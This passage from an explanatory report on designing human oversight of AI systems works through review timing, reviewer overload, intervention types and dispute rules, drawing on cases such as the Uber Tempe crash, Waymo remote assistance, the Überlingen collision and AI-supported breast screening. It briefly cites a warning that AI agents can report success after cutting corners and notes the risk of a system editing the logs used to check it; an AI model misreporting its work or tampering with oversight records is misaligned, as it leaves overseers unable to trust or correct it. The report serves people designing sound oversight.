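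The difference may be that a citation lets the reviewer check the address in the document, while a heatmap shows which words influenced the system but still leaves her to judge the whole CV. However, the court experiment compared aided reviewers with unaided ones and did not measure how often the aided reviewers caught the assistant's own mistakes. Until someone measures that, an organisation should treat explanations as an aid to speed or understanding and not count on them to raise the catch rate.

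### Recording a judgement before seeing the system's

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may never form a view of her own. One remedy is to have her record her judgement before she sees the system's, then let her reconsider.

Benk and Miller (2026) offer some indirect support in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no AI. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with extra information. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

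Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the recommendations lowered people's thresholds, so they needed less evidence to accept a theme. Shifts of the size Benk and Miller measured would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to between 7% and 10%, and would also raise the rate of themes correctly found. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

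This matters if one kind of error is worse than the other. An investigator who accepts a suspect on thinner evidence will accuse more innocent people, even if her overall accuracy stays the same. But the group that kept its threshold never saw a recommendation, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see one after making up their minds. Cecil and colleagues note that advice can still shift a decision at that point.

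*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for keeping the judgements separate. Suppose a person and an AI system are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and they disagree in 32%. If another person, also right 80% of the time, settles each disagreement, total accuracy is about 90%. If the original reviewer sees the AI's answer instead and picks the right answer in 60% of disagreements, accuracy is about 83%. The gain requires another judgement in nearly a third of cases, and it shrinks if people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong.

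Recording the reviewer's first view also shows what they would have decided alone. In the mission-computer experiment, participants who lacked information about the situation did about as well as the others once they had seen the AI's answer, but only because the AI was right. An office that stores both the first and final judgements can count how often its reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

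The main drawback of having reviewers explore the evidence without a recommendation is that it takes longer. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision this way, and 28.9 seconds when they simply received a recommendation. Over 1,000 decisions, that is 13.5 hours instead of eight. Reviewers may also dislike the extra work, as the graders in the study by Faas and colleagues did.

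An organisation can limit both drawbacks by asking for an independent first judgement only where it is most useful. If this adds ten minutes to each of the city's 3,000 recommended refusals, it takes 500 hours a year. Asking for it in a random tenth of the cases takes 50 hours and still shows how the recommendations influence caseworkers. The software shouldn't identify these cases in advance, and it should lock the first answer. Otherwise, a busy caseworker may enter a guess and correct it afterwards.

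### Passing information between roles

Each overseer learns things that the others need, even when there is no problem to escalate. In the aid office, the main flows might look like this:

| From | To | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Analyst | Each override, with a reason and the document that led to it |
| Analyst | Caseworkers | A warning about a pattern, with examples and what to check |
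| Appeals staff and second reviewers | Caseworker | How her overrides and her accepted recommendations turned out |
| Analyst | Manager and compliance officer | The size of the problem, who it affects and the decision she needs |

Case reports have to be short or caseworkers won't write them, but the analyst needs more than a count of overrides. Suppose she receives 60 overrides in a month. If 25 of them cite seasonal work and include the family's contract, she can look for the same error in files with no override, which she couldn't do from the total alone.

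A warning from the analyst changes what caseworkers should do, and the formula for β shows by how much. Overall, 8% of recommended refusals are wrong. Suppose the analyst finds that 30% are wrong for families with seasonal work. That means 2.3 correct refusals for each wrong one, and β falls from 2.3 to about 0.5. Caseworkers should then object to a recommended refusal for these families unless the file gives them reason to think it is correct. When the provider fixes the problem, the analyst has to withdraw the warning, because caseworkers who still followed it would overturn many correct refusals.

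People also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Gaube and colleagues list missing feedback loops among the causes of lost expertise. An office might tell a caseworker that 14 of her 20 overrides were right, which helps her judge whether she objects too readily. But if she also accepted 200 recommendations and 12 were wrong, she won't find out unless someone reviews accepted cases too. Feedback on overrides alone could make her more cautious about objecting without showing her the errors she missed.

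Feedback from appeals has a similar gap because some families never appeal. A second review of randomly chosen cases avoids this gap. The caseworker should get the results within weeks, while she still remembers the file, and her manager should not use them to decide her pay or promotion, so that she can report her doubts honestly.

### Information from outside the system

Overseers can be misled if everything they see comes from the system they oversee. The aid system might record "income verified" because it found a figure in the register, even if that figure is a year old. A dashboard that counts verified incomes would then still show a perfect result if the register stopped updating.

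The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case to a person. One of the EDPS's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was available to patients of a British health service practice. In a 2018 report, the health care regulator described cases where the checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. Because a symptom checker that misses a heart attack hasn't detected a problem to report, evidence of the error has to come from what happened to the patient.

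The EDPS nevertheless recommends that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale for their decisions. Both can help if someone has checked them against outside evidence. Suppose the aid system marks 1,000 recommendations as 95% certain. The office checks 200 of them at random, expecting about ten errors, and finds 30. So the recommendations are right only about 85% of the time, and caseworkers should know this before they rely on the score.

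AI agents make the problem harder because their reports cover many steps that nobody watched. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that an agent can appear to succeed when it has only partly succeeded, for example because it lost track of key information or cut corners.

For each important harm, an overseer should therefore have at least one source of information that the system does not produce. The aid office could use the register's update log, families' payslips, appeal results and phone calls to a sample of applicants. A second AI model can help, but it may share the errors of the model it checks, as Fang and colleagues found. The office should also prevent the system from editing these sources, because a log that the system can write to is no longer independent of it.

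## Timing reviews and interventions

Reliable information doesn't help an overseer who gets it too late. The designer has to decide when people review the system's outputs and how long they have to step in. Both depend mainly on how soon a wrong output would cause harm and whether anyone could undo the harm.

### Four times to review

People can approve an output before it takes effect, watch the system continuously, step in when software raises an alert, or review results afterwards.

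| Timing | What it suits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Harm that is hard to undo, if the output can wait | Staff time and delay for every case, including the correct ones | Reviewers approve by routine, or a queue builds up |
| Continuous watching | Fast processes that a person can follow | One person's full attention for each system, or for a few | Attention lapses |
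| Intervention on an alert | Rare problems that software can detect early | Time spent on false alarms | The alert doesn't come, comes too late or gets lost among others |
| Review afterwards | Harm that people can undo, and patterns across many cases | Little per case | The harm is permanent, or nobody picks the case for review |

Requiring human approval before an output takes effect can prevent even immediate harm, as long as the output can wait. This works for an insulin dose, which a doctor can hold back for an hour, but not for a car's steering command. Approval also has to come before the first harmful step, which may be earlier than the final decision. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. An officer who checks the match after the arrest may release the suspect, but by then the police have already detained an innocent person.

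A week has 168 hours, so watching one system around the clock takes more than four full-time jobs. People also notice less the longer they watch. Alerts free them for other work, but catch only problems that somebody foresaw when setting up the alert.

When an office makes large numbers of decisions, reviewing them afterwards is often the only practical choice. But if it reviews a random 5% of its refusals, a wrongly refused family has a 95% chance of never having its file reviewed. The EDPS recommends reviewing a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and ensuring that the sample represents different groups. This makes the sample more useful, but the office still finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect.

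A single system may need reviews at different times. In the city's aid office, a wrong refusal can cause a family to lose its home, so a caseworker should check it before it goes out. If a payment is €20 too low, the office can add the difference next month, so a later review is enough. The city can also correct an overpayment in its accounts, but a family that has already spent the money may fall into debt when asked to repay it. The planners should therefore judge reversibility from the family's position as well as from the city's accounts.

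### When a person is too slow

Suppose an AI system controls the flow of liquid into a chemical tank, and a wrong command will make the tank overflow after 60 seconds. The monitoring software takes 10 seconds to detect the fault and sound an alarm. The operator then takes 15 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to understand the problem and 10 to close the valve. The total is 75 seconds, so the tank overflows 15 seconds before the valve is closed.

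A better display that showed the tank and the likely cause might help her understand the problem in 20 seconds, which would bring the average total down to 55 seconds. But if her total times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, she would still be too late in about 31% of cases.

The plant therefore needs an automatic safe state, in which the software closes the valve as soon as it detects the fault. Even if the valve takes the full 10 seconds to close, the flow stops at second 20. The tank is then in no danger of overflowing while the operator works out what happened and decides whether to reopen the valve.

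Some automatic stops will be unnecessary, but the operator could rarely cancel one in time. The valve has to start closing by second 50, 40 seconds after the alarm, to be closed by second 60, and she needs 55 seconds to notice the alarm and understand the problem. Delaying the stop to give her a chance to cancel it would use up the plant's safety margin and gain very little. If unnecessary stops are a serious problem, the plant should improve the fault detection instead.

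Stopping an AI system isn't safe everywhere. In air traffic control, the fallback has to be controllers who can guide aircraft without the software. A designer should add up the times for every harm that requires a quick human response. The draft European standard also lists this topic.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a safety driver behind the wheel.

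| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and ignores her earlier positions after each change |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
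| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |

The software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to recognise that the pedestrian was in the car's path, then suppressed braking for another second. That left 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact, too little time for anyone to respond.

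Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but she got no alert when the suppression began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe.

In an emergency like this one, braking therefore depended on the safety driver alone, and she had to spot the danger herself. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Video showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

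Uber could have discovered this from the cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with an automatic emergency brake. Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat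 worse, but it would have worked whether or not the driver was looking.

After the crash, Uber changed its braking system in ways that help even when nobody notices danger. It kept Volvo's brake active, phased out the suppression and allowed its own software to brake hard even when that could only soften a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. To make it more likely that a person notices danger, Uber also brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds.

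### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis now operate with remote human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents respond when a car's software requests help rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

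Remote agents can't prevent a collision that is a second or two away. The median one-way message delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 mph travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent still needs time to look and think. In 2026, a Waymo car braked without human help before it hit a student in Santa Monica. The student reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

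Remote help suits a car that has stopped and can't determine how to continue, but people can make mistakes even then. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

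The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. But the car was already in a safe state when it sent the question, and the agent's answer took it out of that state. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the car waited, which may have influenced the agent. Because the car could safely have waited a few more seconds, Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus.

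*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises answers from seven companies, all of which said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in this incident accepted it. Markey is a critic of the industry, and one incident can't show how often cars accept bad advice, but a designer shouldn't rely on the software to catch the overseer's errors without testing that it does.

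The same inquiry found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard for the maximum acceptable delay. Short delays matter more when someone is steering a car remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph, than when a stopped car needs a yes-or-no answer. Several companies said their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they lose timely contact with the remote agent. This default is sensible if the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

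Waymo's 70 agents supply about 11,800 hours a week for more than 400,000 rides, or less than two minutes per ride. That may be plenty if most rides need no help. Outsiders can't tell, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in.

### When reviews pile up

The same calculation shows whether any group of reviewers can keep up. Suppose software flags 600 cases a day and each takes four minutes to review, which adds up to 40 hours of work. Five reviewers with six productive hours each have 30 hours, enough for 450 cases, so the backlog grows by 150 cases a day.

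After 20 working days, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait nearly seven working days if reviewers take them in order. If the office holds outputs until someone approves them, everybody now waits more than a calendar week. If it releases them before review, reviewers are checking outputs already in use, though the office may still call this approval in its written procedure. The reviewers could keep up by spending three minutes on each case instead of four, and under pressure they may do so without telling anyone.

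Suppose 60 of the 600 flagged cases are really wrong. The office has four main options:

| Option | Wrong cases that reviewers see each day | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Seven reviewers instead of five | All 60 | Two more salaries |
| A higher threshold that flags only the 450 most suspicious cases | 57, if the other 150 contain three errors | Three errors a day get no review |
| A random sample of 450 flagged cases | About 45 | About 15 errors a day get no review |
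| A system that handles a quarter fewer cases | All 45 that it now produces | A quarter of the cases wait or go elsewhere |

Adding staff is the best option if errors are serious, but seven reviewers would have little spare capacity. They can handle 630 cases a day, so clearing the backlog of 3,000 would take 100 working days, and the backlog would grow on any day one of them was absent. Eight reviewers can handle 720 cases a day and would clear it in 25 working days.

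If the office can't hire anyone, raising the threshold usually finds more errors than reviewing a random sample. To check some cases below the threshold as well, reviewers could take the 430 most suspicious cases each day and a random 20 of the other 170. Over 20 working days, they would check 400 of these less suspicious cases, which would show whether errors there are as rare as the office assumes.

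Slowing the system down makes sense if waiting does less harm than a wrong output. It suits a temporary surge or a recently updated system that people don't fully trust yet. It would be a poor choice for emergency aid, unless caseworkers could decide the remaining applications by hand.

Whatever the office chooses, it needs a rule for overload. Reviewers should start with the cases where harm will come soonest, even if others have waited longer. The rule should also state what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time, because otherwise the software's default setting will apply. It is safer to hold a refusal, but usually safer to release an emergency payment.

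### Kinds of intervention

An overseer who finds a problem in time needs a way to act on it. Interventions range from ignoring one output to shutting down the whole process, and they have different technical requirements.

| Intervention | Example | What it needs technically |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | A hiring manager ignores a score and assesses the applicant herself | An output that triggers nothing by itself, and access to the original material |
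| Override | A caseworker replaces a recommended refusal with approval | An editable result that later steps in the process actually use |
| Reverse | An office cancels a wrong debt notice and repays the money | A record of the earlier state and of everything the output set in motion |
| Halt | A technician stops the scoring of applicants | A stop control that works even if the system doesn't respond, and a way to deal with half-finished cases |
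| Move to a safe state | Software closes the valve of a chemical tank | A tested fallback and a trigger that doesn't depend on the faulty part |

Even a simple intervention can fail for technical reasons. For example, a caseworker might change an amount at noon, only for an overnight update to restore the system's figure. The EDPS warns that controls are often unresponsive or unclear, and that many systems give automation priority over manual input.

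Reversing an output is often harder than overriding it. Suppose the aid system wrongly marks a family as ineligible, and the housing office copies that mark the same night. If the housing office then rejects the family's application, correcting the aid record a week later won't reverse that decision. The software would have to record who received the wrong result so that the aid office could send each of them a correction.

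A halt may also leave work unfinished. If a payment system stops after sending half of a batch, staff have to know which payments went out, or some families will receive two payments and others none.

The organisation can choose the intervention in advance or leave the choice to the overseer at the time. Gaube and colleagues allow for both. When harm is seconds away, as when a tank is about to overflow, the organisation has to choose in advance because the overseer has no time to compare options. For slower problems, an experienced overseer may find a better response than the written procedure, such as limiting the system to simple cases instead of stopping it.

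### Whether the overseer can use them

Building on work by Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues say that an intervention can succeed only if the overseer is able to act and the action is feasible in the situation.

The ability to intervene includes authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of what is happening, and coordination with others who share the task. Uber's safety driver could brake at any moment and had completed three weeks of training, but she didn't know that someone was in the road. Waymo's remote agents may face a different limit. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. An agent outside that team who sees a car blocking an ambulance would have to involve the team, so the time needed to intervene includes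 the handover.

The feasibility of an intervention depends on whether it is available and would reduce the risk, how much effort and money it takes, how often people need it, and what harm it could cause. An intervention can also stop being feasible as time passes. Until about two seconds before impact in Tempe, hard braking could have stopped the car in time. After that, the driver could still brake or steer, but she could no longer rely on stopping before the crash.

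An intervention that requires many staff may be infeasible even when there is plenty of time to act. Suppose the city's manager has the authority to halt the aid system. The office receives 12,000 applications a year, or 48 on each of 250 working days. Without the system, each would take 40 minutes to decide. That is 32 hours of work a day, more than five caseworkers can supply at six productive hours each. If she has only three to spare, families will soon be waiting weeks for emergency aid, so she will hesitate to halt the system. She could instead stop only the recommended refusals, about 12 a day, and let the approvals continue. Deciding those 12 would take eight hours of work a day, which two caseworkers can manage.

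## Resolving disagreements

Without the aid system's recommended refusals, the city's caseworkers have eight more hours of work a day, so their manager may want to keep the system running even when a technician suspects a fault. If the city hasn't decided beforehand who settles such a dispute, the more senior or more stubborn person may win, or the system may keep running while they argue.

Reviewers can also disagree with the AI system or with each other. The city could use these rules:

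| Dispute | Who decides | What happens meanwhile | Who learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker disagrees with the system's recommendation | The caseworker, but she needs a colleague's agreement to refuse aid that the system recommended | The office sends no refusal | The analyst who looks for patterns in the system's errors |
| Two caseworkers disagree about a file | A third caseworker | The office sends no refusal | Both caseworkers, and whoever writes the office's standards |
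| The technician wants to stop the system and the manager wants to run it | The technician can stop it, and a director decides if the manager objects | The system stays off and caseworkers decide by hand | Everyone who can stop or restart the system |

### A person against the AI system

When a person and an AI system disagree, organisations usually let the person decide. In the radiology department that Gaube and colleagues describe, the radiologist may accept, reject or ignore the tool's result, but a disagreement is a reason for her to look again or seek a second opinion. The air traffic controllers they describe have more choices. They can adjust a suggested flight path, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or switch off a function for a while and return to manual procedures.

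Letting the person decide works well when she knows something the system doesn't, such as what a family told her on the phone. It works less well when the system is right more often than she is. Suppose a caseworker and the system disagree on 200 files, and the system is right about 120 of them. The office would get 120 files wrong if it always followed the caseworker and 80 wrong if it always followed the system. A second caseworker who picks the right side three times out of four would reduce that to 50, but she would have to read all 200 files.

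The office can avoid some of this reading by considering which mistake does more harm. A caseworker could approve a family on her own authority when the system recommends refusal, but would need a colleague's agreement to refuse a family when it recommends aid. The extra effort then falls on the decision that could leave a family without money, whereas staff at the Polish job centres had to justify every departure from the software's result. But a caseworker in a hurry may approve doubtful applications, so the office should also check a sample of approvals.

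Delaying the refusal while the colleague reads the file doesn't help a family that can't pay this week's rent, so the office might pay a small first instalment immediately.

After a disagreement, somebody should establish who was right before developers use it to change the system. In the air traffic example, developers study which suggestions controllers accepted and rejected to find failures and retrain the models. If they treated every override as a correction, they would train the controllers' mistakes into the system.

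### The Überlingen collision

Sometimes there is no time for a second opinion. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was alone at two radar screens and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision warning systems (TCAS) in the two cockpits issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The two systems exchange signals so that the crews receive complementary instructions.

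The Boeing's crew followed the automatic warning and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the conflicting order, and all 71 people on board died.

A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out twice that the system's automatic instruction was to climb. After his first objection, a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about the automatic instruction and repeated his instruction to descend.

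Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the rules were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against the automatic instruction. Neither the airline's rules nor those of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, clearly specified what a crew should do if the controller's instruction and the automatic one conflicted. The Boeing's airline had trained its pilots to follow the automatic instruction even against a controller's orders, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

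Either order of precedence would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had used it. If both had followed the automatic instructions, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The crews died because they followed different rules, and neither could find that out in 36 seconds.

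There were still good reasons to put the automatic instruction first. It covered both aircraft, and it came only when normal separation had already failed. ICAO therefore strengthened its procedures from November 2003 to stress that pilots should follow the instruction and never manoeuvre against it. This doesn't mean AI systems should generally take priority over people. TCAS has one narrow task and coordinates two crews who can't consult each other, which is very different from recommending who should get emergency aid.

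A designer should therefore decide who or what takes precedence in any dispute that leaves no time for discussion, put the same rule in every manual and have people practise it. Anyone who is overruled also needs to know at once. The BFU recommended transmitting the cockpit instructions to controllers, which might have kept the Zurich controller from repeating his order.

Aviation authorities could have learned this earlier. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend, just before they received an automatic collision warning instructing them to climb. They obeyed the controller, while the crew of the other aircraft followed their own automatic instruction to descend. The pilots avoided a collision by sight, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators urged ICAO to emphasise that crews must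 always comply with the automatic instruction, but they did not send their recommendations until about 18 months later, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

### Two reviewers who disagree

Two caseworkers who disagree about a file usually have more time than a pilot, but they also need a rule for settling the disagreement. Suppose two caseworkers independently review all 3,000 recommended refusals, of which 240 are wrong. Better documents have raised the share of wrong refusals each one catches to 80%, and each mistakenly flags 5% of the correct refusals.

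| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong refusals that get through | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 80% | 5% | 48 | 138 |
| Either objection suffices | 96% | 9.75% | 10 | 269 |
| Both must object | 64% | 0.25% | 86 | 7 |
| A third reviewer settles splits | 89.6% | about 0.7% | 25 | 20 |

If either caseworker's objection is enough, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens with 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors. But a correct refusal stands only if both accept it, which happens with 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of correct refusals. If both must object, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of errors.

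A third reviewer catches 80% of the errors on which the first two split. They split on 32% of errors, so the share the office catches rises from the 64% that both caught to 89.6%. The false-alarm rate is 0.725%, which is the 0.25% of correct refusals to which the first two both object plus 5% of the 9.5% on which they split.

Requiring both reviewers to object would let 86 wrongful refusals through, which is worse than using one reviewer and misses the city's goal of 60. A busy office may still want to use this rule because the second reviewer reads only the 330 files the first objected to. The third-reviewer rule needs a full second reading of all 3,000 files and a third reading of about 339. It is clearly the best of the four rules if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as an unjustified payment, as the city assumed. Acting when either reviewer objects becomes better only if a wrongful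 refusal is more than about 16 times as bad.

These figures are optimistic, because reviewers tend to split on difficult cases. If the third reviewer caught only 60% of the errors that the other two split on, the total catch rate would be 83%.

The figures also depend on the reviewers working independently. Suppose the second caseworker copies the first one's answer half the time, and an objection from either is enough. The pair catches 80% of errors when she copies, the same as one person, and 96% when she doesn't. The average is 88%, so 29 wrong refusals get through instead of ten. Disagreements also fall by half, from 339 to about 170, which a manager might mistake for her staff becoming more consistent. The software can make copying harder by hiding the first answer until the second caseworker has recorded hers.

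The two caseworkers could discuss the file instead of asking a third person. This is often quicker, and one of them may have noticed a document that the other missed. However, a junior caseworker may give in to a senior one who is wrong. The office could let them talk first and send the file to a third caseworker if they still disagree after a day. The third caseworker should read the file before seeing their arguments.

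Splits can also reveal a problem with the office's standards. If 80 of the 339 splits concern self-employed parents, the caseworkers probably interpret the income rules for those parents differently. Rewriting those rules would take less work than settling the same disagreement every few days.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-studied case of two reviewers checking the same material. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference or an arbiter settles the case if necessary. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the rest may have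 been invisible at the time of screening.

Researchers have tried adding AI to this arrangement in several ways. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, an AI system served as a third reader whose results the two radiologists couldn't see. If its risk score was above a set limit, the case went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI system could therefore start a discussion, but people decided the outcome. Adding AI as a third reader did better than conventional reading. The study also tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more.

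The largest randomised evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

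*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table adds the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and the earlier detection results.

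| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's limit for an acceptable increase was 20%, so the result shows that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. The rise in cancers found at screening is much firmer evidence of a benefit, although some of the extra cancers might have turned up at the next screening or never caused harm.

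Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which is about what the routing would produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that roughly 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, so every 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can reserve second readers for the highest-risk mammograms. It can't show that this routing caused the rise in detected cancers, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's marks. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection by itself, so the marks and scores probably account for much of the increase.

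The MASAI trial compared ways of allocating readers. It did not randomly assign disagreements to a consensus meeting, a third reader or a rule that either reader's objection is enough, so it provides no comparable evidence about arbitration. A programme that copied MASAI would still have to decide what to do when two radiologists disagree, or when a lone radiologist disagrees with the AI system.

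The city might copy the routing by giving a second caseworker only the files with the highest risk of error. It would first need a score that finds those files reliably. It would also need a way to learn of errors it missed, as screening programmes do from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A missed cancer usually comes to a doctor's attention eventually. This also lets researchers check how disputed readings turned out, as Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) did for a programme with two independent readers in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. But if a family is wrongly refused aid and doesn't appeal, the city may never find out.

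### The AI Act's two-person rule

The AI Act itself sets the rule for two reviewers in remote biometric identification. The legal definition, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data.

Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act's preamble justifies this requirement on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

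This is the rule that one reviewer's objection is enough to block a match, because it leaves only one confirmation. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and the two reviewers are as good as the caseworkers above. Together they would let four wrong matches through and block 88 of the 900 correct ones. If the second reviewer copied the first reviewer's decision half the time, 12 wrong matches would get through.

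The Act requires two people to verify an identification separately, but it gives only limited protection against one copying the other. Under the preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record each person's check automatically, and one of the two can be the person who operates the system. According to DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight has headings on reviewers' independence and on technically preventing unreviewed identifications.

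The article also does not specify what happens when the two people disagree. Read literally, "at least two" might allow a deployer to ask a third person and act if she confirms the match. About ten of the 100 wrong matches would then get through instead of four. A deployer that kept asking until it had two confirmations would eventually get almost any match approved, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Deployers should therefore treat one rejection as final unless new evidence appears, such as a clearer photograph.

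The rule has a wide exception. It doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to detention or deportation. Police looking for a kidnapped child may not have time for a second check, but many identifications are less urgent. Lawmakers could limit the exception to cases where delay would be dangerous, and require a second person to check the match as soon as possible afterwards.

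### One overseer against another

Disputes between overseers are harder to settle with a third reading because overseers often disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. Suppose experts check 50 of the aid system's recommended refusals each week and usually find four errors, but this week they find nine. The technician wants to stop the recommended refusals. The manager thinks the result is bad luck and doesn't want to add to her staff's workload.

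Both have a point. If the system's true error rate is still 8%, chance alone will produce nine or more errors in about one week in 60. The technician can't prove a fault, and waiting another week for more data could mean more wrongful refusals.

The technician and the manager can settle part of their dispute by separating its questions. The technician should judge whether the error rate has probably changed. The manager knows how many files her staff can decide by hand. Neither should decide alone how many wrongful refusals must be prevented to justify eight hours of work a day. If the city's limits don't answer that question, it should go to a director who has no deadline of her own. In the air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues call for clearly separating compliance roles from operational ones, and compliance staff can suspend a system themselves.

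The director needs a deadline for her decision, perhaps the end of the next working day, and a rule for whether the system runs until she decides. If it keeps running, the manager can prolong that by asking for another meeting. Keeping it off gives the manager a reason to bring the dispute to the director quickly.

### Rules for stopping and restarting

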